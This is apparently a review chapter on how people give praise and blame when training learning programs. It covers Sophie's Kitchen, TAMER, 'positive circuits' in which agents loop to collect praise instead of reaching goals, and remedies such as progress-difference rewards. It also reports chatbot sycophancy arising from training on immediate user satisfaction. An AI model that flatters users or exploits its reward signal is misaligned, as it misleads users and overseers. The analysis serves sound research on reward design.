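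Designers can also reduce users' politeness through the machine's behaviour. Reeves and Nass suggest that when a character on a screen asks whether the user wants to replace it, it should mention that some people like to change characters now and then. This makes the choice less personal, so the user has less need to be polite. A request for ratings could likewise mention that many users find faults. None of these experiments tested such wording, which would act only on b.

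Cheng and colleagues argue that training for users' immediate satisfaction has probably already made chatbots more sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. Cheng's team recommends testing models for sycophancy before release and training them on longer-term outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction. For advice about a quarrel, that could mean checking weeks later whether the two people had made up, because a user's pleasure at hearing "you were right" doesn't directly affect whether the other person forgives them.

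## Teaching a simulated cook

In most of the experiments so far, people rated a machine after it had finished its work, but people who train a machine directly respond while it is still learning. In 2006, researchers at the MIT Media Lab used a video game called Sophie's Kitchen to study how people give this kind of feedback. Participants gave far more praise than blame, even at the start, when the simulated cook did little worth praising.

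### Sophie's Kitchen

For *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. The flour, eggs, spoon, bowl and baking tray start on the shelf. Sophie can turn left or right, pick an object up, put it down, or use one object on another. It has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt with a reward of −1 and send Sophie back to the start.

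Participants could train Sophie only through feedback, not instructions. They dragged the mouse up to send a positive message or down to send a negative one, and the distance set a reward between −1 and 1. They could click on an object to mark the message as being about it. They trained Sophie for as long as they liked and then earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake it could bake alone, so misleading praise could reduce their pay.

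Sophie learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate, Q, of how much reward each action leads to in each situation. After every action, the program updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.3 × [r + 0.75 × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward just received, and max Q(s′, a′) the estimate for the best action in the new situation. The 0.3 sets how fast the estimate changes. The 0.75, the discount factor, sets the weight of later reward relative to immediate reward. The formula treats praise and blame symmetrically and assigns each reward to the action Sophie has just taken, whatever the trainer meant by it.

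All but one of the participants taught Sophie the task. On average, 69.8% of the rewards they gave were positive. Most participants, 16 of the 18 by a later count, gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of their training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. If trainers were equally likely to lean either way, at least 16 of 18 would lean positive in only about one in 1,500 experiments. The early praise counts against Thomaz and colleagues' initial explanation, that Sophie earned more praise as it improved.

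This early surplus of praise may have been deserved. A robot that can't yet bake a cake may still do something sensible, such as picking up the flour. Trainers may also have judged Sophie against its earlier behaviour, as people did with the virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. In the notation r = q + b, the game recorded every r, but nobody measured q.

### Forty-five trainers out of 46

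In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) call the balance between praise and blame "reward positivity". They had shown how common a positive balance is in an earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. For that paper, they re-examined the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER, a program that learns to predict a trainer's reward and chooses the action with the highest prediction. Twenty-seven had taught it Tetris, and the other 19 had taught it "mountain car", in which a simulated car must build up speed between two hills to reach the top of one.

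Knox and Stone found that 45 of the 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward in total. The exception, a mountain car trainer, gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more positive than negative reward even though their programs couldn't clear ten lines a game, and many of those programs averaged less than one line.

The eight bad Tetris players are the best sign in the tally that people praise more than the work deserves. But a bad game of Tetris can still include many reasonable moves. The praise could also have caused the bad play, since a program that gets praise for nearly everything can't easily tell good moves from bad ones.

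The surplus was smaller in a later experiment by Knox and Stone, in which 42 people trained a simulated robot to cross a small maze. Only 66.7% gave more positive than negative reward. They were randomly assigned to versions of the program with different discount factors. The more weight a version put on later reward, the less positive its trainers were (a rank correlation of −0.54). Versions that put more weight on later reward also reached the goal less often, partly because too much praise can keep such a program from finishing. Their trainers therefore had more to criticise. One trainer found that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

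Trainers evidently adjust their balance of praise and blame to the learner. The balance shifted when the discount factor changed, which should not have happened if the surplus of praise were only a fixed habit of good manners.

### Rewarding the next action

Some of the praise for Sophie was guidance rather than a judgement of what it had done. The instructions described the messages as feedback, but many participants said in interviews that they had used object-specific rewards to show Sophie what to use next. For eight people, fewer than half of these rewards concerned the object Sophie had last used. Fifteen of the 18 participants sent rewards about the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf.

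Thomaz and colleagues argue that such a reward could only have meant "pick this up", because no correct way of baking the cake includes an empty bowl or tray on the shelf. This isn't quite right about the tray. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) gives an example of a successful sequence in which the tray stays on the shelf until the batter is ready. But it is hard to see what a reward for an untouched tray could be feedback on.

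Q-learning applies this kind of message to the wrong action. Suppose every estimate is zero, Sophie turns left to face the shelf, and the trainer clicks on the bowl and sends a reward of 1. The formula adds 0.3 to the estimate for turning left and nothing to the estimate for picking up the bowl.

Guidance would probably make the balance more positive, since pointing to the one right object takes less effort than warning against several wrong ones. It may have mattered most early on, because many participants tried object-specific rewards at first and gave them up when they seemed to do nothing. Guidance could therefore explain part of the first-quarter surplus, which Sophie's later improvement can't explain.

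But people can also give negative feedback in advance. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* gives the examples of scolding a child or a dog sharply for something it has not yet done. Some of Sophie's trainers likewise said they had marked objects they didn't want it to use. Thomaz later let players give guidance separately, with the right mouse button, and Sophie learned faster. This confirms that guidance was useful, but not that it had caused the surplus.

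### Blame that seems to do nothing

A trainer who punishes Sophie sees no immediate reaction. The program lowers a number, and the effect may not show until Sophie is in the same situation again. Thomaz and colleagues suggested that people might think they were being ignored and stop using blame.

Thomaz changed Sophie to respond visibly to blame. After a reward below −0.25, the new version reversed its last action if it could, for example by putting down an object it had just picked up. It updated its estimates as before. Ninety-seven people played online with either the original or the new version.

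| Average per training session | Original Sophie | Sophie that undid actions |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.94 | 4.37 |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 6.40 | 3.87 |
| Actions before the first success | 209 | 165 |
| Actions in total | 256 | 224 |
| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42.0 |

Every difference except the one in total actions was significant, but Thomaz used one-tailed tests, which make significance easier to reach. Backing out of a mistake would help Sophie avoid disasters even if trainers didn't change their behavior. The improvement in learning is therefore weak evidence about why people had preferred praise.

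The trainers' impressions are more relevant. MacQuarrie (2012), summarizing a 2008 journal article by Thomaz and Breazeal, reports that the change helped participants feel that Sophie was not ignoring their negative rewards. This supports the first half of the explanation, that blame had seemed useless. Testing the second half, that people blame less as a result, would require comparing how much praise and blame the two versions received.

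### Silence in place of blame

Several of Sophie's trainers said they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Many dog trainers believe the same about dogs. They reward good behaviour with treats and withhold them for bad behaviour, so the dog learns from the missing treat.

In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) studied how often people train machines this way. A virtual dog stood in the middle of a screen, and a rat appeared at one edge every two seconds. Trainers had to teach the dog to run toward the rat, and could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers called trainers reward-focused if they responded to more than half of the correct actions but fewer than half of the incorrect ones.

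In the first two studies, 125 training sessions were reward-focused, 93 were balanced, and 6 relied mainly on punishment. But some of the volunteers came from dog-training groups, and in one study people with more dog-training experience were significantly more likely to be reward-focused. Among paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 86% of sessions were balanced and 11% reward-focused. So praise without blame is partly a teaching method that some people had learned before the study.

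Loftin and colleagues give formulas for how likely silence is after a right or a wrong action:

P(silence | right) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Here μ₊ is how often a trainer stays silent after an action that seems right, μ₋ is how often the trainer stays silent after one that seems wrong, and ε is the chance of misjudging an action. One of their examples of a reward-focused trainer has μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9. They estimated ε at 0.085 in the volunteer studies. With these values, silence follows 17% of right actions and 83% of wrong ones, so it is fairly clear evidence that an action was wrong.

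If the dog is right half the time, 90% of this trainer's explicit feedback is positive, although none of it is meant kindly. A trainer who responds to nine in ten right actions and four in ten wrong ones would give about 69% positive feedback, almost the same as the average for Sophie. Praise can therefore outnumber criticism just because people respond more often to right actions than to wrong ones.

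Sophie's trainers weren't silent very often, giving an average of 0.77 rewards per action. Assuming at most one reward per action, about 54% of actions received praise, 23% blame and 23% nothing. If every silence had meant disapproval, approval would have led by only 54 to 46. This estimate is rough because it combines two group averages, and some silences must have been hesitation or inattention. Still, a modest amount of silence meant as disapproval could account for most of the missing blame.

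Loftin and colleagues also built a program that infers a trainer's habits during training and interprets silence accordingly. It learned the whole task in significantly fewer steps than a similar program that ignored silence, so the silences did carry information.

### Praise as a message

The explanations so far treat feedback as a message about what to do. A theory from psychology generalizes this idea. In an example from Ho et al. (2015), parents give a child, Eve, a sticker when she uses the toilet. The sticker could be an incentive, in which case Eve should do whatever earns the most stickers. Or it could be a signal that she did the right thing, in which case she has no reason to collect stickers for their own sake.

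*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) argues that people use reward mostly as a signal to the learner of how good an action is. It describes an experiment in which people trained a virtual dog to follow a path to a goal. Nearly everyone rewarded the steps along the path as well as the arrival. Some of the dogs ran standard reinforcement learning programs and went back along the path to earn the same rewards again, but people kept rewarding the steps.

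A person rewarding results would have had good reason to stop praising, but a person who meant "yes, that's the way" had less reason to, because the step was still in the right direction. On this view, praise outnumbers blame partly because a route to a goal has many correct steps and each one gets a "yes". The experiment can't rule out that some trainers felt sorry for a confused dog or didn't notice that it was exploiting them, but neither assumption is needed to explain their behaviour.

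### Reluctance to hurt

Thomaz and colleagues also suggested that people might feel bad about punishing Sophie, or treat it as a social being that needs encouragement. If such feelings depend on the learner seeming alive, a dog should get less punishment than an arrow. Loftin and colleagues tested this by showing Mechanical Turk workers the same learner pictured as a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. In two further studies, the dog cried out whenever a trainer punished it.

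| Learner on the screen | Bonus for good training | Sessions | Reward-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | $0.25 | 178 | 14% |
| Robot | $0.25 | 213 | 10% |
| Snake | $0.25 | 76 | 9% |
| Arrow | $0.25 | 52 | 12% |
| Dog that cried | $0.25 | 25 | 24% |
| Dog | $0.75 | 52 | 10% |
| Dog that cried | $0.75 | 46 | 24% |

Trainers did not treat the dog significantly differently from the robot, or the snake from the arrow. The crying dog seemed to make some people more reluctant to punish, but the researchers found no significant difference in either study. Across both studies, 17 of 71 sessions with the cry were reward-focused, compared with 30 of 230 without it. That difference would be barely significant if the sessions were independent, but some people contributed more than one. The researchers also couldn't check whether participants had their sound on, so a real effect could be larger than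 these figures suggest.

The arrow is less of a problem for the media equation than it looks, because Reeves and Nass held that plain text is enough to make people polite. People might therefore be as lenient with an arrow as with a dog. A later experiment with a cute robot varied appearance more directly.

Another follow-up gives the best support for a social explanation. According to MacQuarrie, when players of Sophie's Kitchen could direct a reward at Sophie, separately from rewards for the task, the amounts of positive and negative reward evened out. This suggests that much of the extra positive reward had been meant for Sophie rather than as an assessment of its last action. But MacQuarrie's summary is brief and gives no figures, and the result doesn't show whether players were being polite or encouraging.

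### How much of the surplus is politeness?

The dog-and-rat task offers a partial answer because the correct action was clear. Participants could see which side the rat was on, so explicit praise for running the other way was either a mistake or meant kindly. Only about 8.5% of explicit feedback in the volunteer studies was wrong, and 3.4% in the Mechanical Turk study with the dog and the robot. These figures include blame for correct actions, and some participants said they had pressed the wrong button. False praise was therefore rare, at least when mistakes were obvious. It is less clear whether a step is useful in Sophie's task, so people had more room to be generous.

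People can also be polite by saying nothing, as when a dinner guest praises the soup and doesn't mention the fish. If a wrong action deserves q = −1 and the trainer says nothing, a learner that counts silence as zero receives r = 0, so the inflation is b = 1. The inflation and the training record are the same whether the trainer stayed silent out of tact or because a dog-training manual advised it. A program that learns to interpret silence can correct for the inflation in both cases, but it couldn't if people praised bad actions outright.

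I suspect politeness accounts for less than half of the surplus. The crying dog raised the share of reward-focused sessions by only about ten percentage points, and that increase may be due to chance. Guidance, teaching methods and unequal silence could produce most of the rest without anyone trying to spare a machine's feelings. But Loftin's categories are coarse, so a trainer who let two in five mistakes pass out of kindness would still count as balanced.

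Researchers could measure the polite part directly by having trainers reward Sophie as usual and then privately grade a recording of the same actions for the experimenter. The private grades would estimate q, and the grades for unrewarded actions would show how often silence had meant disapproval. Researchers could also tell some trainers beforehand that Sophie treats silence as neutral. Trainers who would otherwise have used silence as a teaching signal should then blame more, while those sparing Sophie's feelings would have less reason to change.

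## Why too much praise can keep an agent from its goal

Sophie's trainers gave more praise than blame, and nearly all of them still taught it to bake a cake. But when a program adds up praise over time, finishing a task means missing out on further praise. In experiments from 2012 on, Knox and Stone found that praise could teach a program to avoid the goal its trainer wanted it to reach.

### Predicting a trainer's praise

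Knox and Stone built the experiments on their earlier method, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). Because people take a moment to react, TAMER divides the feedback from each key press among the actions taken shortly before it, which in the later experiments meant 0.15 to 0.4 seconds earlier. It then fits a small reward model, R̂(s, a), that predicts the reward the trainer would give for action a in situation s, and picks the action with the highest predicted reward.

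TAMER looks no further than the next action. To study learners that plan ahead, Knox and Stone built VI-TAMER, which models the trainer in the same way but chooses actions by value iteration, a standard planning method. For every situation s, it repeats the update

V(s) ← max over a of [R̂(s, a) + γ V(s′)]

Here V(s) is the estimated total reward from s onwards, s′ is the next situation, and γ is the discount factor. On a map of 30 squares, the program updated every square about 40 times between moves, so its actions were almost perfect by its own predictions. If it still failed at the task, the cause was what it was maximising, not poor planning.

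### Discounting and tasks that end

With a discount factor of γ, a reward k steps away has γ^k times the weight of an immediate one. At γ = 0.99, a reward's weight falls below half when it is 69 steps away, and at γ = 0.7, when it is two steps away. At γ = 0, only the reward for the next action counts, and at γ = 1, all rewards count equally.

Programmers who write the reward themselves rarely set the discount factor γ below 0.9. Knox and Stone noticed that researchers working with human reward had usually chosen lower values, such as 0.75 for Sophie and 0 for TAMER. One team used 0.99, but its steps lasted five milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead kept only 13% of its weight. Knox and Stone suspected that low values had worked better because of surplus praise.

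It also matters whether the task ends. Sophie's attempt is over when the cake is in the oven, and any later reward belongs to the next attempt. Researchers call such tasks episodic. A continuing task, such as keeping a room tidy, has no end, so every action can affect all later reward.

### The positive circuit

Suppose a trainer wants a robot to follow a path of 19 steps to a goal. The trainer gives a reward of 1 for each step forward and does nothing when the robot steps back. A robot that walks back and forth then earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, an average of 0.5 a step. If it never stops, the total is

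0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99 this comes to 50. One formula in the 2012 paper by Knox and Stone misprints the sum as 100, but the text beside it gives the right figure. Going straight to the goal earns

1 + γ + … + γ¹⁸ = (1 − γ¹⁹)/(1 − γ)

which is only about 17.4. At γ = 0.7 the order reverses, with about 1.7 for walking back and forth and 3.3 for going to the goal.

A loop like this, which earns net praise on every round, is called a positive circuit. When the discount factor γ is 1, the total praise from repeating the loop grows without limit and eventually exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal.

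Even when the discount factor γ is low, the robot may do better by looping than by finishing, because it can walk most of the path and start looping just before the end. One square from the goal, stepping back and forward forever is worth γ/(1 − γ²), so the reward for the last step must be larger than that. The table shows how this threshold rises with γ.

| Discount factor | Back and forth for ever | Straight to the goal | Reward the last step must exceed |
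|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 8.6 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 17.4 | 49.7 |
| 1 | No limit | 19 | No reward is enough |

If each key press is worth 1, two presses at the goal are enough to make the agent go there when the discount factor is 0.7. At a discount factor of 0.99, the trainer would need to press 50 times in a single step, which lasted only 0.8 seconds in the experiments.

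The loop in this example arises because the trainer stays silent after backward steps, not because any step was overpraised. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) describe two ways to break such a loop. The trainer can reward only the arrival, or punish backward steps enough to offset the reward for forward ones. With −1 for each step back, walking back and forth at γ = 0.99 yields a total discounted reward of at most about 0.5.

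But a little inflation makes the circuit rewarding again. If the trainer's private verdicts are 1 and −1 and politeness adds 0.25 to both, each round earns 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5, which is 0.25 a step, or about 25 in the long run.

The problem can also arise without a human trainer. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes the problem in programs that learn by copying an expert and earn reward for each action that resembles the expert's. If that reward is never negative, a program may move in loops to collect more reward instead of completing the task, a fault known as survival bias.

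### A constant bonus rewards delay

The effect of inflation is easiest to isolate when it is the same at every step. If a trainer adds b to each reward and the task takes T steps, the bonus adds up to

b + γb + … + γ^(T−1) b = b(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

For positive b, this sum grows with T, so a slow worker collects more of the bonus than a fast one. The next table gives the total for b = 0.2.

| Steps until the task ends | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
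|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.67 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 12.7 | 20 |
| Never ends | 0.67 | 20 | No limit |

At 0.7, a robot gains practically nothing by delaying, but at 0.99, a robot that never finishes collects almost six times as much bonus as one that takes the shortest route.

In a continuing task with a discount factor γ below 1, a constant bonus b at every step raises the total discounted reward of every behaviour by the same amount, b/(1 − γ), so it does not change which behaviour is best. A bonus that depends on what the robot does can change which behaviour is best.

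### Nineteen mountain cars

Knox and Stone first looked for positive circuits in the old records of the 19 people who had taught TAMER the mountain car task. They fitted a model of each person's rewards, kept it fixed, and had a separate learning program try to maximise the predicted reward under 15 discount factors. Each run lasted 4,000 attempts, and an attempt stopped after 400 steps if the car had not reached the hilltop.

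At a discount factor of 1, the car never reached the top in the last 500 attempts with any of the 19 models. At 0.99, the same was true of 18 models. Yet with every model, the car collected more predicted praise per attempt at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. At 1, performance was good at first and then collapsed, and when Knox and Stone watched the cars from five of the models, all five were circling.

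Even the model of the one trainer whose praise and blame balanced apparently failed like the others. Feedback that is balanced overall can still reward one particular loop.

The weakness of this analysis is that the trainers had taught a program that responded only to immediate reward. None of them saw a car going in circles for praise, so they had no chance to change their feedback in response. Trainers in Knox and Stone's next experiment had that chance.

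### Forty-two trainers and a thirsty robot

The second experiment used the small maze from the previous section. It had 30 squares, and the shortest route took 19 steps. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk taught a simulated robot frog, the "Kermitbot", to find water as fast as possible. One key gave a reward of 1 and another a reward of −1, and trainers could press a key repeatedly for a stronger signal. Knox and Stone randomly assigned the trainers to VI-TAMER with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

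Success fell as the discount factor rose. The published p-values are consistent with full success (five visits to the water) for 10 of 10 trainers at a discount factor of 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at 1. The groups were small, and six of the eight trainers missing from the analysis were in the two groups with the highest discount factors. But even if all three missing trainers at 1 had succeeded, that group's total would have been only 4 of 10.

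Within each group, robots that never reached the water had received a more positive mix of feedback than those that did. A trainer would normally praise a good pupil more than a bad one, but the reverse makes sense if praise was keeping the robots in loops. At a discount factor of 0, every trainer gave more positive than negative reward, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more negative than positive.

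Knox and Stone then checked every trainer's reward model for loops whose rewards added up to a positive total. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models. About half of the trainers who gave mainly negative reward had created such a loop. The models without any came from trainers who gave less than 0.63 units of positive reward for each unit of negative reward.

Their papers give three different figures for this result. The 2012 paper and the results section of the later article, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, both give 83.3%. The article's preview of its findings gives 86.6%, almost certainly a slip, since no whole number of trainers out of 42 comes to 86.6%. Knox and Stone's 2013 paper, *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, gives 66.7%. In the 2012 paper, 66.7% was the share of trainers who gave mostly positive reward, so the two figures probably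 got mixed up.

The 83.3% is the share of models in which a robot with a discount factor of 1 would loop for ever, not the share of robots that looped. Many of those models came from successful sessions at lower discount factors. The program may also have contributed to some of the loops, because its model generalised slightly from each square to its neighbours and could predict praise for steps that nobody had praised.

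An independent experiment suggests that people do create such loops. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to respond to individual steps taken by virtual dogs that had to follow a path to a house and stay out of a garden. Responses ranged from −1 to 1. Ho's team added up the responses along a six-step loop through the garden and back onto the path. The sum was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged 1.20.

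People in the first experiment judged isolated steps by different dogs, so they never saw a loop. In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight game days, and on the last day it walked the whole loop. Twenty-four of them still gave net praise, though the average fell to 0.67. The dog walked the loop only once, and more people might have stopped praising it if it had kept repeating the loop. But they are very unlikely to have thought the dog didn't care about future treats, because 92% of people in the first experiment said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

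### Looking only one step ahead

The simplest remedy is a low discount factor. When it is 0, the program compares only the immediate reward for each action, so a loop has no accumulated value and a constant bonus cancels out. This is also easier to compute, since the program only has to learn to predict the next reward. At the time, Knox and Stone recommended short-sighted learning for practical uses.

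A trainer must teach every step to a program with a discount factor of 0. The program can learn that people approve of turning left at a certain corner, but not that the purpose of the turn is to reach the water. It can't find a better route than the one the trainer has in mind, and it has no incentive to take an action that draws a little disapproval now but leads to a better result later.

Chatbot designers have largely adopted this remedy, though apparently not for this reason. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out that the training methods behind ChatGPT and similar systems treated each reply as a separate task, which amounts to a discount factor of 0 between replies. They call this decision unexplained, since a conversation has many turns. As a result, a chatbot trained this way has no incentive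 to prolong a conversation to get more praise later. A constant bonus doesn't favour longer replies either, because the reward comes only after the last word of a reply.

Short-sighted learning doesn't prevent flattery, because flattery can raise the next rating. Training on longer-term outcomes, as Cheng and colleagues recommended, might help. But if designers did this by adding up users' ratings over a whole conversation, politeness at each turn could make longer conversations more rewarding, and positive circuits could return.

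### Making the task continue

Knox and Stone's other remedy was to make the task continue after the robot reached the water. The program treated the robot's return to the start as another step, so the next round's praise counted as a result of reaching the goal. In the example of the 19-step path, a robot that keeps completing the route earns 1 on every step. At a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total is 100, twice as much as for walking back and forth.

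They repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 trainers. Full success no longer declined steadily with the discount factor: 14 of 20 trainers fully succeeded at 0.9, 19 of 23 at 0.99 and 12 of 23 at 1. The lower result at 1 is unsurprising, because endless undiscounted sums are a poor guide to which behaviour is better. Among the successful trainers, the balance of praise and blame was also unrelated to the discount factor when that factor was below 1.

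The robots that planned ahead had learned something about the goal itself. Knox and Stone started each successful robot from ten different squares off the best route, and 18 of the 19 trained with a discount factor of 0.99 reached the goal from all ten. They then blocked the route two squares before the goal. Nine of the 19 found a way round, compared with one of 14 trained at 0.9, one of 12 trained at 1, and none trained below 0.9. Robots with different discount factors may have explored different parts of the maze during training, which could explain some of the gap in the first test. Still, the tests suggest that short-sighted learning leaves a robot less able to reach the goal when its starting point or route changes.

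Making the task continue works only if the trainer praises progress more than movement. In the experiment with isolated steps, Ho and colleagues found a group of 17 people who tended to reward a dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. With feedback like that, the dog can get as much reward by pacing up and down the path as by completing the route, whether or not the task ends.

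The remedy also required the program to treat a fresh start as something the robot had caused, even though the maze task really ended at the water. That is easy to arrange in a simulation that can restart endlessly, but harder with a person who needs one job done and then stops giving feedback.

### Where the second remedy fails

VI-TAMER could update every square because there were only 30. In a larger task, a program has to concentrate on situations it can soon reach. Knox and Stone imitated this limit with a version called AVI-TAMER, which planned by trying out routes of up to 40 steps from the robot's current position.

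In the continuing task with a discount factor of 0.99, robots running the original version first reached the water after a median of 70 steps, compared with 250 for those running AVI-TAMER. Knox and Stone again attribute the delay to surplus praise. The program gave every square a starting value of zero, and praise raised the values of the squares it updated. Familiar squares therefore had higher values than unfamiliar ones, so the robot stayed near them, and the trainer could not praise it for reaching the water.

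AVI-TAMER also made far fewer updates, a median of 589 per step against 4,800, which might be a simpler explanation for its poor results. Knox and Stone doubt this because the number of possible routes grows so fast that four times as many updates would have extended the thorough part of the search by less than one step. They did not run a test in which both versions made the same number of updates. Starting the values near the trainer's average reward might stop familiar squares from attracting the agent, but they left that for later work.

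Making the task continue brought no clear improvement in overall success with AVI-TAMER. It did help in the mountain car analysis, where the learning program also updated mostly nearby situations. At a discount factor of 0.99, the car needed 153 fewer steps per attempt than in the version of the task that ended, but performance at discount factors above 0.9 was still much worse than at lower ones.

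The last experiment added a black pit closer to the start than the water. When reaching the goal is the only way to end a task, punishing every step teaches the robot to finish as soon as possible. The pit ruled this out by giving the robot a quicker way to end the task. If each step earns a reward of −1 and γ is 0.99, the discounted total is −17.4 for a 19-step walk to the water but only −4.9 for a pit five steps away, so the robot would learn to jump into the pit.

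With the pit in place, VI-TAMER again did significantly better when the task continued than when it ended. But in the version that ended, AVI-TAMER was significantly more likely than VI-TAMER to reach the goal ten times. Knox and Stone suspect that AVI-TAMER, the weaker planner, was less likely to find the positive circuits. When a reward favours the wrong behaviour, making a program better at maximising it may make the results worse.

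### Comparisons leave the bonus undetermined

Asking people which of two attempts is better cancels out any bonus that both attempts share, but Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) show in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* why this is not enough when a program later adds up the learned rewards. The usual method assumes that people prefer the attempt with the higher total reward. If both attempts have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward for every step raises both totals equally and predicts the same preferences, so the comparisons can't reveal which constant is right.

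Adding a constant to the reward at every step can reverse the agent's task. Knox and colleagues describe a maze where each step gives a reward of −1, so the best plan is to reach the goal quickly. If the learned reward is 2 higher on every step, each step gives +1 and the best plan is to stay away from the goal.

Including what happens after an attempt ends partly solves this problem. The 2023 paper by Knox and colleagues adds steps after the end in which nothing happens and the reward is fixed at zero, which gives the program a reference point. This moved the learned rewards closer to the right level, but not all the way. In tests on 90 small mazes with simulated preferences, they compared a program that added up the learned values with one that picked the action with the highest value. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total correctly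 predicted which would do better. This is because a program that adds up rewards will keep going if some loop has a positive total and will try to stop if every loop has a negative one.

### Paying for the change in a rating

Capping the total reward limits what an agent can earn from an endless loop, but it does not guarantee that the agent will finish its task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested a capped reward that was modelled on needs an agent can satisfy, such as hunger, rather than given by people. In both tasks, the agents satisfied their needs and ended the attempt without solving the task, although solving it would have earned more.

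A more precise approach is to pay for changes in progress. *ViStep-RL* (2026), which concerns agents that carry out long visual tasks, proves which rewards pay nothing for going in a circle. Let φ be the agent's measured progress before a step and ψ its progress afterwards. Every loop earns exactly zero in total if, and only if, the reward has the form

F(φ, ψ) = h(ψ) − h(φ)

for some function h. One direction is easy to see, because gains and losses cancel when the agent returns to where it began. For the other, define h(x) as the reward for going from 0 to x. Going from 0 to x and back must earn zero, so the return trip costs h(x). Going from 0 to φ, then to ψ and back to 0 must also earn zero, which leaves only h(ψ) − h(φ) for the middle step.

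People don't naturally give rewards in this form, as the experiments with dogs and robots show. But a designer could ask them to rate how far the work has got, and then pay the program for the change between one rating and the next. A constant bonus would cancel:

(q₂ + b) − (q₁ + b) = q₂ − q₁

If all steps count equally, the whole attempt is then worth the last rating minus the first, however long it takes. The program gains nothing by delaying, although it could still benefit from behaviour that makes people especially generous at the end.

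## A robot with a cute face

A learner's looks could change its reward even if its behaviour stays the same. In the dog-and-rat task, trainers treated a dog much as they treated an arrow, but both were small drawings on a screen. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) changed the face of a real robot and compared how much people praised and blamed it. They also proposed a way to correct for excess praise.

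### Fourteen people and two faces

The robot had a jointed arm, which tried to pick up a soft toy and put it in a target spot. An iPad on the robot's front showed one of two faces, each just a pair of eyes. The cute face had large eyes with highlights, set low enough to leave a big forehead. The researchers based it on the baby schema, a set of infant features that the zoologist Konrad Lorenz thought makes adults want to care for the young. The plain face had smaller eyes, set higher up.

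Each of the 14 participants judged both versions. For each face, the robot replayed four recorded attempts from a stock of 12. Two were successes or near-successes, and two were clear failures. Participants could press "p" for praise or "n" for criticism at any point. The researchers told them the feedback would be processed later, so nobody expected the robot to respond.

In Sophie's Kitchen, a trainer's praise affected what Sophie did next, so it was hard to tell whether high praise reflected generosity or good performance. Replaying recordings avoids this problem because praise can't change a recording. The private judgement q should be about the same for both faces, apart from chance differences in which recordings each person saw.

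Participants rated the cute face 4.0 out of 5 for cuteness and the plain face 2.79, a significant difference. On average, they gave 2.65 times as much praise as blame to the cute robot and 1.71 times as much to the plain one. A one-tailed test of the difference in these ratios gave p = 0.061, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Eggers and colleagues rightly say in their results that they can't confidently claim an effect, but they say in their conclusion that cuteness has a "statistical impact" on feedback.

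Even the plain robot got more praise than blame, although half of its attempts failed. People may have praised the arm for reaching the toy before it failed to place it, so the praise isn't necessarily inflated. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, found that people often gave such partial credit. Thirty-six people scored a robot from 1 to 10 as it tried to pick three matching cards. Successes averaged 9.87 and failures 4.20. Some people gave failures credit for each card that belonged to the right answer, others for how nearly the chosen cards satisfied the rules, and many for both.

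### What the sample allows

A paired test has one fewer degree of freedom than it has participants, so a test on 14 people has 13. Eggers and colleagues report 13 for the cuteness ratings but 14 for the feedback. The printed p-value fits 13, so the 14 is probably a slip and makes no practical difference.

The choice of a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction, matters more. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.12. The test statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to 2.2 for the difference between the ratios, so the cute face may have slightly reduced the ratio of praise to blame or more than doubled it. If the true effect is as large as the observed one (d of about 0.44), a new study of the same design would need about 42 people for an 80% chance of detecting it in a two-tailed test. It would need more people if the true effect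 is smaller than the observed one, as is often the case with small studies.

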